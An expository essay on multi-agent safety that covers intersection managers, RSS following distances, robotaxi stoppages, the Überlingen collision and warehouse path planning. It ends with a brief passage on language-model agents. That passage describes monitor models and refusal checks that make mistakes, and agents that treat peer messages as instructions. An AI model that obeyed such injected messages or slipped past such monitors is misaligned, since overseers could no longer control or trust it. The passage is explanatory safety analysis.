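In a simulated junction with one lane in each direction and about one car arriving per second, the manager added less than a tenth of a second to the average journey. All the traffic lights tested were already over capacity at that rate. Cars in this early simulation could not turn or change speed inside the junction. A later version with three lanes in each direction allowed both, and the average delay was still at most about 0.35 seconds.

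The size of the tiles affects how much traffic the junction can handle. When the whole junction was one tile, only one car could cross at a time, and traffic eventually came to a standstill at about 0.65 cars per second. Cars that had slowed down while waiting for a reservation took longer to cross, which slowed the cars behind them even more. Smaller tiles avoid this but require more computation. *Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Intersection Management* (2020), a survey, describes the same tradeoff across four kinds of reservation system. The least restrictive kind lets cars use any part of the junction, including lanes for oncoming traffic, but requires a lot of computation.

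Human drivers cannot make reservations, so Dresner and Stone keep traffic lights for them and let driverless cars cross on red when the tiles they need are free. With many human drivers, this was little better than ordinary lights. When only 5% of drivers were human, the average delay fell sharply, but in light traffic the human drivers waited longer than at ordinary lights.

### Settling the order without a manager

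A central manager is too expensive for a quiet junction, so in *Replacing the Stop Sign* (VanMiddlesworth, Dresner and Stone, 2008), cars settle the order of crossing among themselves by radio. Within 75 metres of the junction, each car repeatedly broadcasts a claim that gives its lane, its direction and the times at which it will enter and leave. It must broadcast the claim for at least 0.4 seconds before entering.

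A car that has stopped at the junction takes precedence over one that is still moving. Otherwise, when two claims conflict, the cars apply these rules:

- If both cars are moving, the one that would leave the junction first has priority.
- If both have stopped, the car on the right has priority.
- If neither is on the right of the other, a car going straight has priority over one that is turning.
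- If the cars are still tied, the one with the lower identification number goes first.

Every car applies the same rules to the same claims, so they should all agree on the order without a central computer. The identification numbers prevent two cars in identical situations from waiting for each other forever.

VanMiddlesworth and colleagues simulated a junction with one lane in each direction. Four-way stop signs and traffic lights were the alternatives.

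| Control | Average delay below 0.2 cars per second | In heavier traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic light | About 18 seconds | Delay rises only slightly up to 0.5 cars per second |
| Four-way stop | At least 3 seconds | Deadlock above 0.35 cars per second |
| Claims between cars | Almost none | Queues grow above about 0.4 cars per second |

Claims work best in light traffic, where most cars can cross without slowing down. In heavy traffic, a car is almost always waiting at the junction, so approaching cars must also stop before they can cross, much as they would at a stop sign. The manager in the earlier simulation handled more than twice as much traffic, although its task was easier because no cars turned.

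Lost messages are more dangerous without a manager. A car may enter the intersection if it receives no conflicting claim, so if another car's claim is lost, it can drive into that car's path. Repeated broadcasts make this unlikely. The system worked normally when fewer than 40% of messages were lost. Collisions occurred in 5 of 1,200 half-hour simulations at losses of 40% to 60%, and in 7 of 200 at 70%.

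The protocol also depends on cars sending truthful messages. A car can get an earlier turn by falsely reporting that it has already stopped, and the protocol does nothing to prevent this. VanMiddlesworth and colleagues suggest random checks and penalties like those for human drivers.

Both systems restrict when a car may enter the junction but not how it drives elsewhere, so a car driven by a learning agent could use either. The coordination itself can also involve learning. *D-HAL* (2023) proposes distributed adversarial learning for driverless cars at intersections.

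### When a car breaks down in the junction

The manager's efficiency depends on cars passing very close to each other. Many of these planned near misses look like imminent collisions to a car's own sensors, so Dresner and Stone make cars ignore other vehicles inside the junction. If one car breaks down, the others may therefore drive straight into it.

To measure the danger, they made one car stop dead in a busy simulated junction and counted how many cars crashed, including the first.

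| Manager's response | Three lanes in each direction | Six lanes in each direction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 90.9 |
| Grants no more reservations | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Also sends a warning that 40% of cars receive | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Also sends a warning that all cars receive | 1.4 | 1.8 |

When a car receives the warning, it starts using its own sensors to avoid other vehicles. Cars that can stop before the junction do so, but those already inside keep going unless they detect an imminent collision. Dresner and Stone first considered making every car stop at once, but this would have left more obstacles in the junction.

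They estimate that their system would reduce collisions at junctions by more than 80%. Driver error causes about 95% of accidents today, so driverless cars would leave about 5%, assuming they make no driving errors of their own. Even if each remaining accident involved 3.2 cars instead of one, the number of crashed cars would be only 16% of today's. But if the manager failed to react, each accident at the six-lane junction would involve 90.9 cars, giving 0.05 × 90.9 = 4.5 times as many crashed cars as today.

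The manager has to detect a breakdown quickly. When it took five seconds to do so, about as many cars crashed as when it reacted immediately but no cars received the warning.

### A safe distance that each car calculates

Cars travelling in the same direction don't need a manager. Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the rule mentioned earlier that makes the rear car responsible for the gap, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate the smallest safe distance as

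d = max(0, vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B)

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to a during that time and must then brake at b or harder. B is the front car's assumed maximum braking rate. The first three terms add up to the rear car's longest stopping distance, and the last term is the front car's shortest.

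Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². The rear car could travel 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 = 65.4 metres before stopping, and the front car could stop within 25 metres. The gap must therefore be at least 40.4 metres.

The assumptions about braking greatly affect how many cars a road can carry. The figures in the table are for cars that are each 5 metres long and keep exactly the minimum distance.

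| Assumption | Smallest safe gap | Cars per hour in one lane |
|---|---|---|
| Front car may stop instantly | 65.4 m | About 1,000 |
| Front car brakes at up to 8 m/s², rear car at 4 m/s² or more | 40.4 m | About 1,600 |
| Both cars brake at exactly 8 m/s² | 12.8 m | About 4,000 |

Much of the following distance between cars allows for uncertainty about how hard the front car will brake. A fleet of identical cars could drive much closer together. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values used to calculate this distance, because those values determine what drivers may assume about each other.

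### Would there be no crashes if every car complied?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues claim that there would be no accidents if all road users followed the rule and its assumptions held. Their proof for a single lane considers the moment when the gap first becomes too small. The rear car still has just enough room to respond and brake, so it either restores the gap or stops without a collision. Once stopped, it may not move off until the gap is safe again. The same argument applies the next time the gap becomes too small.

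*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm that the rule prevents collisions along the direction of travel. This makes an error in the mathematics unlikely, but the proof still relies on the assumptions about braking and response times.

If the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops after 20 metres instead of 25. A rear car that followed the rule exactly would then be 5 metres short and would hit the front car at about 6 m/s, even though the rear driver had done nothing wrong. Worn brakes on the rear car, or a sensor that detects the front car too late, could also cause a collision.

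The claim is therefore true for this simple road if complying includes staying within the assumed limits. That condition is much harder to meet on a real road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the model to lane changes, junctions and pedestrians, but they accept that a driverless car cannot avoid every crash in mixed traffic. For example, a car surrounded by others on a motorway has nowhere to go if one swerves into it. So RSS aims only to ensure that a car never causes an accident.

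The following-distance rule also doesn't guarantee that traffic keeps moving, because a stationary car satisfies it.

### Waymo's cars at dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many of its traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the streets. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the road with their hazard lights flashing.

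Waymo's cars make most decisions on board, and their software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. But according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a car sometimes requests a confirmation check before it proceeds. During a power cut, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up. Some had to wait for a response, which added to the congestion.

The requests made remote staff a central bottleneck in an otherwise decentralized fleet. Suppose the staff can answer 40 requests a minute and normally receive 30. If a power cut raises that to 100, the backlog grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and a car that sends a request at that point waits 15 minutes. The waiting cars block the road even though the staff may be answering each request as quickly as usual.

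Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so most crossings may have gone well. It does not say how many cars requested confirmation or how long they waited, so it is impossible to tell how much of the congestion they caused. The dark signals themselves caused severe delays, and police had to direct traffic at some junctions.

Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some stopped robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, so clearing the road could require moving particular cars first. That is difficult if the cars and the remote staff treat each vehicle separately. A central planner could help with this coordination problem, even if each car can avoid collisions on its own.

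Waymo used central control to end the disruption. It paused the service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It also announced a software update that gives cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. Waymo said it was adapting its confirmation checks, which dated from the early days of the service, to the size of its fleet.

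### Later stoppages

A more serious stoppage happened in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that 80 to 100 driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on major roads, and that several other vehicles rear-ended stopped cars. Some passengers were stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours. Police reported no injuries, according to the AI Incident Database.

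凤凰网 attributes the stoppage to lost communication with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk" response that stopped the cars where they were. Baidu had not published the exact cause by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), although a passenger said customer service had blamed a network fault.

If this explanation is correct, the cars' fallback was unsafe for the road they were on. Under RSS, a driver who hits a stopped car from behind has usually failed to keep a safe distance. But many human drivers follow too closely, so a car that stops in a fast lane is dangerous even if it isn't responsible for the collision.

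China suspended new robotaxi permits after the stoppage and resumed issuing them in July (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*). A draft national standard would require cars to operate safely on their onboard systems when communication is unreliable or remote assistance fails. In August, Apollo Go returned to parts of Wuhan, mostly in the suburbs.

Waymo had further disruptions in San Francisco. On 4 July 2026, dozens of its cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. On 18 November, Waymo suspended its service after several cars had trouble with flooded streets and caused traffic jams, according to Campbell (2026), *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*.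 The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand.

Neither disruption required central control to fail. Cars running the same software are likely to respond to the same flood or traffic jam in the same way, so many can fail together even if each makes its own decisions. By August 2026, Waymo was operating in 15 US cities, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that the company's cars kept meeting situations they had no set response for.

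### Two layers of protection in the air

Air traffic has central and local enforcement at the same time. Each control centre is responsible for a region of airspace. Its controllers tell pilots by radio which altitude and course to follow, so that aircraft stay a prescribed distance apart. When an aircraft crosses into another region, its crew switches to that region's controllers. This is another arrangement like factored shields, except that humans check the movements.

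The onboard layer is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which intervenes only when two aircraft have come dangerously close. It first warns the crews about nearby traffic. If the danger continues, it gives them coordinated instructions, telling one crew to climb and the other to descend. The pilots carry out the instructions themselves.

These two layers gave conflicting instructions on 1 July 2002 near Überlingen in southern Germany. A Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing courses, under the control of a centre in Zurich. They collided, and all 71 people on board died. The German air accident investigation bureau (BFU) reconstructed the events in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

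| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 128 | An alarm alerts a controller in Karlsruhe, who tries to warn Zurich but cannot get through by phone |
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews about nearby traffic |
| 43 | The Zurich controller tells the Tupolev's crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend |
| 29 | The controller again tells the Tupolev's crew to descend |
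| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller does not notice |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev's crew to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's crew had started to descend by the time TCAS told them to climb. The copilot pointed out the contradiction, but the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS's instruction to descend, so both aircraft were descending.

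### Why the layers need a rule of precedence

Either layer could have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed its instructions. The controller had told only the Tupolev to descend, so under the controller's instructions the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet.

| | Boeing stays level, as the controller expects | Boeing descends, as TCAS instructs |
|---|---|---|
| Tupolev climbs, as TCAS instructs | safe | safe |
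| Tupolev descends, as the controller instructs | safe | collision |

The aircraft collided 1,110 feet below their original altitude. If the Boeing had stayed level and the Tupolev had descended in the same way, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,110 feet beneath it. Merging lists of allowed actions in the corridor caused the same problem. Two correct enforcers can be unsafe together if each agent can choose which one to obey.

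The two crews had no clear shared rule about which instruction to follow. BFU found that the international regulations on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and the Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* adds that ambiguous international rules had led national regulators and manufacturers to interpret the procedures differently. Under US rules, pilots were already supposed to follow TCAS, according to Albright in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*.

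In October 2002, three months after the collision, BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS even if a controller gives the opposite instruction before, during or after the TCAS instruction, unless following TCAS would be too dangerous. In 2004, it added that pilots should never manoeuvre opposite to the direction TCAS gives.

There are good reasons to give TCAS precedence over the controller. TCAS coordinates its instructions to the two crews, whereas the controller spoke to only one of them. Putting the controller first would have worked only if the Boeing's crew had known to ignore TCAS and stay level. TCAS is also a backup for when ground control has failed to keep aircraft apart, so giving the controller precedence would disable it when it was needed.

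Giving TCAS precedence overrides the controller's plan for other aircraft. FlightGlobal quotes the investigators' warning that crews who follow TCAS may have to depart from the controller's altitude instructions and ordinary right-of-way rules. The controller therefore needs to know when TCAS has taken over. At Überlingen, the controller missed the radio message that reported this, and BFU recommended that aircraft send the information to the ground automatically.

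A clear rule would probably have prevented the collision, but it would not have corrected the failures on the ground. Air traffic control should have separated the aircraft long before TCAS had to intervene. The controller was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, a practice the company had tolerated for years, and maintenance work had disabled a visual collision alarm and the main telephone lines.

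A near miss over Japan in January 2001 had already shown the danger. According to Albright, a controller gave one of two Japan Airlines aircraft an instruction that conflicted with TCAS. The aircraft, together carrying 677 people, missed each other by about 35 feet because the pilots saw each other in time.

Dresner and Stone's junction also needs a rule for which layer takes precedence, and the rule changes in an emergency. Normally, the manager's reservation overrides what a car's sensors seem to show. After a breakdown, the manager's plan is no longer reliable, so the warning gives the sensors precedence.

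### Fixed rules for drivers that learn

The intersection protocols, RSS and TCAS all apply fixed logic and do not learn from experience. Pilots and controllers can learn, but the rule of precedence should not depend on a particular crew's experience.

Waymo uses machine learning in its driving software, but its cars were programmed to treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). Waymo changed how its cars respond to power cuts by updating the whole fleet, so individual cars did not have to learn the new response by getting stuck again.

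Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose that a car use reinforcement learning to choose among manoeuvres, such as following or overtaking another car, while RSS, a fixed safety rule, limits what it may do. RSS has the same role here as a shield has for a learner.

They argue that road tests alone cannot show that a learned driver is safe enough. Human driving causes roughly one fatal accident per million hours, and they want driverless cars to be a thousand times safer, with one per billion hours. At 30 miles an hour, a billion hours is 30 billion miles. Even a test that long would prove little, because a car with exactly that accident rate would have about a 37% chance of completing it without a fatal accident. Any change to the driving software would also mean restarting the test.

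As with a shield, the proof for RSS still holds when the learned policy changes. But the car also has to detect other vehicles correctly, and a rule about following distance can't guarantee that. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose several independent sensing systems and estimate that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to test them. The recordings can be reused when the software changes, whereas a road test of the driving policy has to start again because other drivers react to what the car does.

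## Warehouse robots

A warehouse floor usually has a single owner, who can program every robot on it and keep most people away. That makes central control much easier than on a road. A warehouse fleet can use three safeguards against collisions:

- A planner gives the robots paths that never put two of them in the same cell at the same time.
- An execution layer keeps the robots in the planned order when one of them is late.
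- Sensors on each robot stop it when it gets too close to an obstacle.

### Planning paths that do not conflict

Computer scientists call the planner's problem multi-agent path finding. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding to More Realistic Settings*, define it on a graph whose vertices are cells of the floor and whose edges connect neighbouring cells. Each robot has a start and a goal, and at each step it either moves to a neighbouring cell or waits. If xᵢ(t) is robot i's cell at step t, the paths of any two robots i and j must satisfy two conditions at every step:

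xᵢ(t) ≠ xⱼ(t)

not both xᵢ(t + 1) = xⱼ(t) and xⱼ(t + 1) = xᵢ(t)

These conditions forbid robots from sharing a cell or swapping cells, the same two kinds of collision as in the corridor. The planner's objective is to get every robot to its goal with as few actions as possible. In the lifelong version of the problem, robots receive new goals when they reach their old ones, and the objective is to maximize throughput, the average number of goals reached per step.

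### When a robot is late

*From Discrete Plans to Real-World Execution* (2025) points out that standard planners assume robots accelerate instantly and carry out every move perfectly. Suppose a blue robot crosses a junction from west to east, and an orange robot crosses from south to north just behind it.

| Step | Blue as planned | Orange as planned | Blue, one step late | Orange with the order enforced |
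|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | West | Far south | West | Far south |
| 1 | Junction | South | West | South |
| 2 | East | Junction | Junction | South |
| 3 | East | North | East | South |
| 4 | East | North | East | Junction |

The plan is valid because the orange robot enters the junction as the blue robot leaves it. But if blue starts one step late and orange keeps to the timetable, both are in the junction at step 2.

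An execution layer prevents this by enforcing the order of the moves instead of their times. It often uses an action dependency graph, which *Streamlining the Action Dependency Graph Framework* (2024) credits to Hönig and colleagues. Each node of the graph is an action. In the version in *A Feedback Scheme to Reorder a Multi-Agent Execution Schedule* (2020), an arrow from one action to another means that the second may not start until the first is complete. Here, an arrow runs from blue's move out of the junction to orange's move into it, so orange waits until blue has left, however late blue is.

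*CREST* (2026), a method for rearranging warehouse shelves, relies on a general guarantee of this kind. Robots don't collide if the arrows form no cycle and all moves happen in an order that respects them. A cycle would arise if four robots stood in a square and each moved into the next one's cell in the same step. The definition of a valid plan allows this, but under the dependency graph each robot would wait for the next one to leave, and none would ever move. *CREST* avoids such cycles by using only plans that stay free of collisions when a robot is one step late. This rules out the rotating square and would also make orange enter the junction a step later.

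Enforcing the order requires communication, because the orange robot has to know when the blue robot has finished. If a message is lost, the orange robot waits, which causes a delay but is safe. *Streamlining the Action Dependency Graph Framework* notes that many of the arrows are redundant and lead to unnecessary messages, and proves that planned waits can be left out of the graph. A breakdown is a bigger problem, because every robot whose next move depends on the broken robot also has to stop.

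Researchers have only recently begun testing planners against delays on a large scale. The League of Robot Runners, a competition sponsored by Amazon Robotics, added random delays and a separate track for execution policies in 2026, according to Chen Zhe (2026), in *[2nd CFP] League of Robot Runners, 2026 Edition!*. The competition results below come from earlier rounds, in which robots always moved on time.

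### Central planning for thousands of robots

Wurman, D'Andrea and Mountz wrote about coordinating hundreds of warehouse vehicles in a 2008 article. Sartoretti, Kerr and colleagues wrote in *PRIMAL* (2018) that most leading planners still scaled poorly beyond a few hundred robots.

In 2021, Li and colleagues reduced the computation with rolling-horizon planning, which plans repeatedly but resolves collisions only within a fixed number of steps. Jiang and colleagues found that this method, combined with two established planners, could handle at most hundreds of robots with one second to plan.

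Their own planner won two of the three tracks in the 2023 League of Robot Runners, which allowed one second per step for up to 10,000 robots. It works in three stages:

1. A fast method called PIBT (priority inheritance with backtracking) moves the robots one at a time in order of priority. If a robot needs an occupied cell, the robot in that cell temporarily inherits its priority and has to find somewhere else to go. If there is nowhere, the robot that needed the cell tries another one.
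2. PIBT repeats this for each step of the planning window, which was 10 steps long for the largest fleets.
3. In the remaining time, the planner picks groups of robots, replans their paths and keeps any improvements.

With 10,000 robots on a map of a sorting centre with about 54,000 cells, PIBT produced a plan within 250 milliseconds.

A central planner can handle many more robots than a central shield. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute a central shield for three robots, and the shielded warehouse simulation described earlier had only two. In the competition, each robot can move forward, turn left, turn right or wait, so 10,000 robots have 4¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ joint actions, a number with more than 6,000 digits. A central shield has to determine which of these are safe, because the learning agents might propose any of them. A planner only has to find one safe joint action, and on a grid where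 robots can stop at once, having every robot wait is always safe.

Because the window is short, the planner may send robots into a traffic jam that forms after the window ends. On four of Jiang and colleagues' test problems, the third stage lowered throughput compared with PIBT alone. After they added penalties that steered robots away from congested routes, all three stages together gave their best results on three of the four. On the most crowded one, with 800 robots in 819 cells, PIBT without the third stage still did best.

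Central planners have continued to improve. *Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Eder, Emmanouil and colleagues, 2026) used AI coding agents to write a central planner for five problems from the 2024 competition. All five use the same map, with 819 free cells. The table shows the average number of tasks the planner completed per 100 steps, alongside the result of the better of the two top competition entries on each problem.

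| Robots | Share of cells occupied | Better competition entry | Planner written by coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12% | 115 | 123 |
| 200 | 24% | 203 | 226 |
| 400 | 49% | 298 | 331 |
| 700 | 85% | 261 | 279 |
| 800 | 98% | 158 | 213 |

The new planner did best on every problem, within the same limit of one second per step. Finding it took 42 hours and cost about $700. With both planners, 800 robots completed fewer tasks than 400 did, because the robots were mostly in each other's way. An owner can respond by removing some robots, and Jiang and colleagues got their best results on three of ten problems by disabling some of theirs.

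### A planner that always keeps a way back

Competition robots jump from cell to cell, but real robots have different speeds and sweep into neighbouring lanes when they turn. Eder and colleagues therefore also had coding agents write a planner for detailed simulations of six warehouses from KNAPP, an automation company. This planner lets a robot start a short path only if it passes two checks:

- The space the robot will sweep through must not overlap with the space needed by any other moving or stationary robot.
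- After the move, there must still be a plan that would bring every robot back to a network of designated positions.

Because the spaces never overlap, a late robot cannot cause a collision as long as it stays on its path. The return plan plays the same role as the backup manoeuvres described earlier, but it also guarantees progress, which the motion filters that led robots into deadlock did not. The network has more positions than robots, so once all the robots are back on it, they can shift into vacant positions like tiles in a sliding puzzle until any given robot reaches its goal. If the oldest unfinished goal takes too long, the planner pauses normal traffic, carries out the return plan and moves that robot to its goal. Eder and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, that robots never collide and that every accepted goal is eventually reached unless the dispatcher withdraws or replaces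 it.

An early version enforced this guarantee so strictly that robots moved almost one at a time and completed almost no orders. With 65 robots, the final version completed an average of 775 orders an hour, 59% more than the 488 completed by KNAPP's own planner. It also did better in the other five warehouses, but KNAPP had not tuned its planner for those.

Eder and colleagues warn that coding agents produce tangled programs that are hard to audit. The design reduces this problem because the complicated part only proposes moves, and the two checks determine which ones go ahead. An auditor could therefore concentrate on the checks.

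### Learned policies that act locally

PRIMAL avoided central planning by training each robot to choose its own moves from what it observed nearby. Its training combined trial and error with examples from an expert planner. *MAPF-GPT* (2024) used only imitation and outperformed earlier learned policies. *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Vyaltsev, Sagirova and colleagues, 2026) presents its successor, LC-MAPF, which adds messages between neighbours. Before it moves, each robot exchanges four rounds of messages with up to 12 others, because only robots in the 12 nearest cells could collide with it in the next step.

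The researchers tested LC-MAPF on a warehouse map of 33 by 46 cells, with up to 128 steps per run.

| Robots | Runs in which all robots reached their goals | Average collisions per run |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 100% | 5 |
| 96 | 100% | 79 |
| 160 | 100% | 487 |
| 192 | 94% | 1,175 |

The success rate can be high despite many collisions, because the simulator makes robots wait whenever their chosen moves would collide. With 192 robots, there was at least one collision for every 21 actions. The policy also depended on its messages. On another set of maps with 64 robots, replacing half of the messages with random noise reduced the success rate from 98% to 77% and raised the number of collisions from 219 to 821 per run.

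The paths were also longer than a central planner's. On maze maps, the robots' total travel time averaged 1.40 times that of the central planner LaCAM*, while the largest version of MAPF-GPT averaged 1.42 times. For lifelong tasks, Jiang and colleagues say that PRIMAL₂, a later version of PRIMAL, took less time to compute moves than rolling-horizon planning but produced worse solutions.

### Why good imitation still leads to collisions

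*Decentralized Master-Mind* (Vyaltsev, Andreychuk and colleagues, 2026) explains one reason these policies collide. Suppose two robots, blue and orange, meet at a narrow passage, and the expert planner lets each go first half the time. Each robot correctly learns to go with 50% probability. But if they choose independently, both go 25% of the time and collide, and both wait another 25% of the time. As in the earlier doorway example, the two good joint actions do not form a Cartesian set, so robots that choose independently cannot reproduce the expert's behaviour.

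The DMM method gives each robot a random initial preference, which it shares with its neighbours and revises over several rounds. In a test with such a passage, the robots chose a valid joint action 94.8% of the time after four rounds and 99.9% after twelve, compared with about 50% for policies that choose independently. A failure rate of 0.1% would still produce about ten collisions or stalls in 10,000 encounters.

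Many researchers therefore add a collision check to learned policies. The usual one, CS-PIBT, takes each robot's preferred moves and uses PIBT to select a combination without collisions. *Work Smarter Not Harder* (2024) found that a simple policy trained in minutes greatly outperformed existing learned policies when it had this check, and recommended that future policies always use one. However, MAPF-GPT did worse with the check on uncrowded mazes, possibly because it uses its previous actions as input and the check had changed some of them.

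With CS-PIBT, DMM solved 1,598 of 1,600 tasks with up to 8,000 robots, more than any other method tested, including search-based central planners. However, the planners had 600 seconds to find a complete solution, while the learned policies had 5,000 steps to reach their goals. DMM also solved mazes with more than a million robots. But CS-PIBT is centralized, and so is another component used in the 1,600 tasks to keep robots from repeating the same positions. These results are therefore strong evidence that local policies work with a central shield, but much weaker evidence that they work without one.

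### Stopping without breaking the plan

Onboard sensors protect against obstacles a planner doesn't know about, such as a fallen box. A planner also can't control where people walk. Amazon says its Proteus robot can safely navigate around employees in open areas, but it doesn't explain how.

Sensors can also interfere with a plan. When the LC-MAPF researchers tested three real robots in a small maze, they removed the other robots from each robot's onboard obstacle map, because a robot would otherwise have steered around any robot in its next cell. This left collision avoidance to the policy. Dresner and Stone made a similar choice for cars at junctions, but their manager had checked every path for conflicts. LC-MAPF does not guarantee conflict-free paths, and in simulations on random maps it averaged about one collision in every two runs with only eight robots.

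It is safer to let the sensors stop a robot but not change its route, because the execution layer can then treat the stop as an ordinary delay. If the blue robot stops in the junction because of a box, the orange one waits, and so does any robot behind it. An emergency stop would be much more dangerous if the other robots kept to their timetables.

### What DeepFleet does

By 2025, Amazon had deployed a million robots in more than 300 facilities. That year, it announced DeepFleet, which it compared to a traffic management system for a busy city. Amazon said DeepFleet would improve the fleet's travel time by 10%.

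*DeepFleet* (2025) describes four models that predict how robots will move. The models were trained on data from Amazon's warehouses, where a central coordinator issues the tasks. The researchers tested them by predicting 60 seconds of movement on seven floors left out of the training data.

| Model | Information used | Parameters | Average position error | Error in predicted congestion delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
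| Robot-centric | Each robot's surroundings, including the 30 nearest robots | 97 million | 8.7 m | 3% |
| Graph-floor | The floor as a network of connected cells | 13 million | 10.8 m | 14% |
| Robot-floor | Each robot and the whole floor | 840 million | 16.1 m | 10% |
| Image-floor | The whole floor as an image | 900 million | 25.0 m | 187% |

The robot-centric model did best overall, which suggests that traffic depends mostly on local interactions. "Local" here refers to the information used for a prediction, not to who controls the robots.

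The models do not prevent collisions, because an average error of 8.7 metres is far too large to keep two robots out of the same cell. When the researchers used the robot-centric model to simulate a fleet, a separate program reserved cells for one robot after another and made a robot wait if a cell it needed was already reserved for another.

Predictions can still help a central planner avoid congestion. Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination* says that the fleet already uses all its available computing time for planning, and that accurately simulating a few thousand robots faster than real time would take too much computing power. It says DeepFleet already makes the fleet 10% more efficient by helping assign tasks and route robots around congestion. But it also says that Amazon is initially using the models to predict congestion and that producing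 task assignments is a longer-term goal, so DeepFleet's predictions probably inform other programs that make the decisions. Neither announcement explains how Amazon measured the 10%, and the paper evaluates predictions, not warehouse efficiency.

### The Erith fire

On 16 July 2021, a fire broke out at a warehouse in Erith, London, belonging to the online supermarket Ocado. *Ocado warehouse fire caused by robot collision delays online food orders* (Bateman, 2021) reports that about 100 firefighters attended and that customers' orders were cancelled. *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (Ocado Group, 2021) says that three robots had collided on the grid where they move. Nobody was injured, the fire damaged less than 1% of the grid, and the site was operating again two days later.

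Ocado attributed the fire to a collision between robots, but Logistics Matters' *Fire at Ocado's Erith CFC* (2021) reported that, according to the London Fire Brigade, the cause was still unclear. Ocado's statement doesn't explain why the robots collided or how the collision started a fire. The planner may have assigned conflicting paths, a robot may have moved out of turn, or a part may have failed, so the fire is not evidence for or against central planning.

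An earlier fire at Ocado's warehouse in Andover had a different cause. A fault in a battery charging unit set fire to a robot's plastic lid, according to the BBC's *Ocado warehouse fire in Andover started by electrical fault*.

If Ocado's account of the Erith fire is correct, a robot collision can do serious damage even when nobody is nearby. Ocado credits measures such as sprinklers with containing the fire, and no path planner can replace those measures.

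### One owner for the whole floor

For a fleet with one owner, the evidence clearly favours central planning. Planners can handle 10,000 robots in real time, and the best learned policies need a central check to get their strongest results. There is also a good case for adding onboard stops, because an execution layer can handle a stop without endangering other robots, but this case rests more on reasoning than on measurements.

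Much of this depends on all the robots having one owner. PIBT pushes lower-priority robots out of the way, and Eder and colleagues' return plan may need to move any robot in the fleet. An execution layer needs truthful reports of completed moves. A competitor's robot might not accept the commands or send the reports.

The planner would then have to treat that robot as a moving obstacle. On an open floor, a robot that can move one cell per step in any of four directions could be in any of 5 cells after one step, 41 after four and 221 after ten. To guarantee a ten-step plan, the planner would have to keep its own robots out of all the cells the other robot could have reached by then. On a crowded floor, that could stop most traffic.

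Learned local policies have not solved this problem either. In the LC-MAPF and DMM tests, every robot ran the same neural network, so the results don't show how robots from different developers would behave together. Companies that share a floor could divide it into zones or agree on a reservation system like the one for road junctions, but someone would still have to manage the zone borders or the reservations.

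## Experiments with groups of language-model agents

An agent built on a large language model can write any message, program or command that its tools accept. It generates text one fragment, or token, at a time. If it chooses from 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, possible messages of 100 tokens. By contrast, a robot on a warehouse floor, even a competitor's, can only move to a neighbouring cell, turn or wait.

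A shield's guarantee depends on a model of what each joint action can lead to, and nobody has such a model for a business email or a change to a large program. Designers of language-model agents therefore train models to refuse harmful requests, have a second model read the messages, or look for warning signs in a model's internal activity. All of these checks make mistakes, so designers can measure how often they fail but cannot prove that the agents are safe.

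Messages between language-model agents are also riskier than messages between robots. A false position report can make a robot misjudge where its neighbour is, but a language-model agent may treat a message as an instruction and change what it is trying to do. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) points out that older guarantees for groups of agents assume fixed message formats and may not hold for free text.

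### Independent agents, peers and orchestrators

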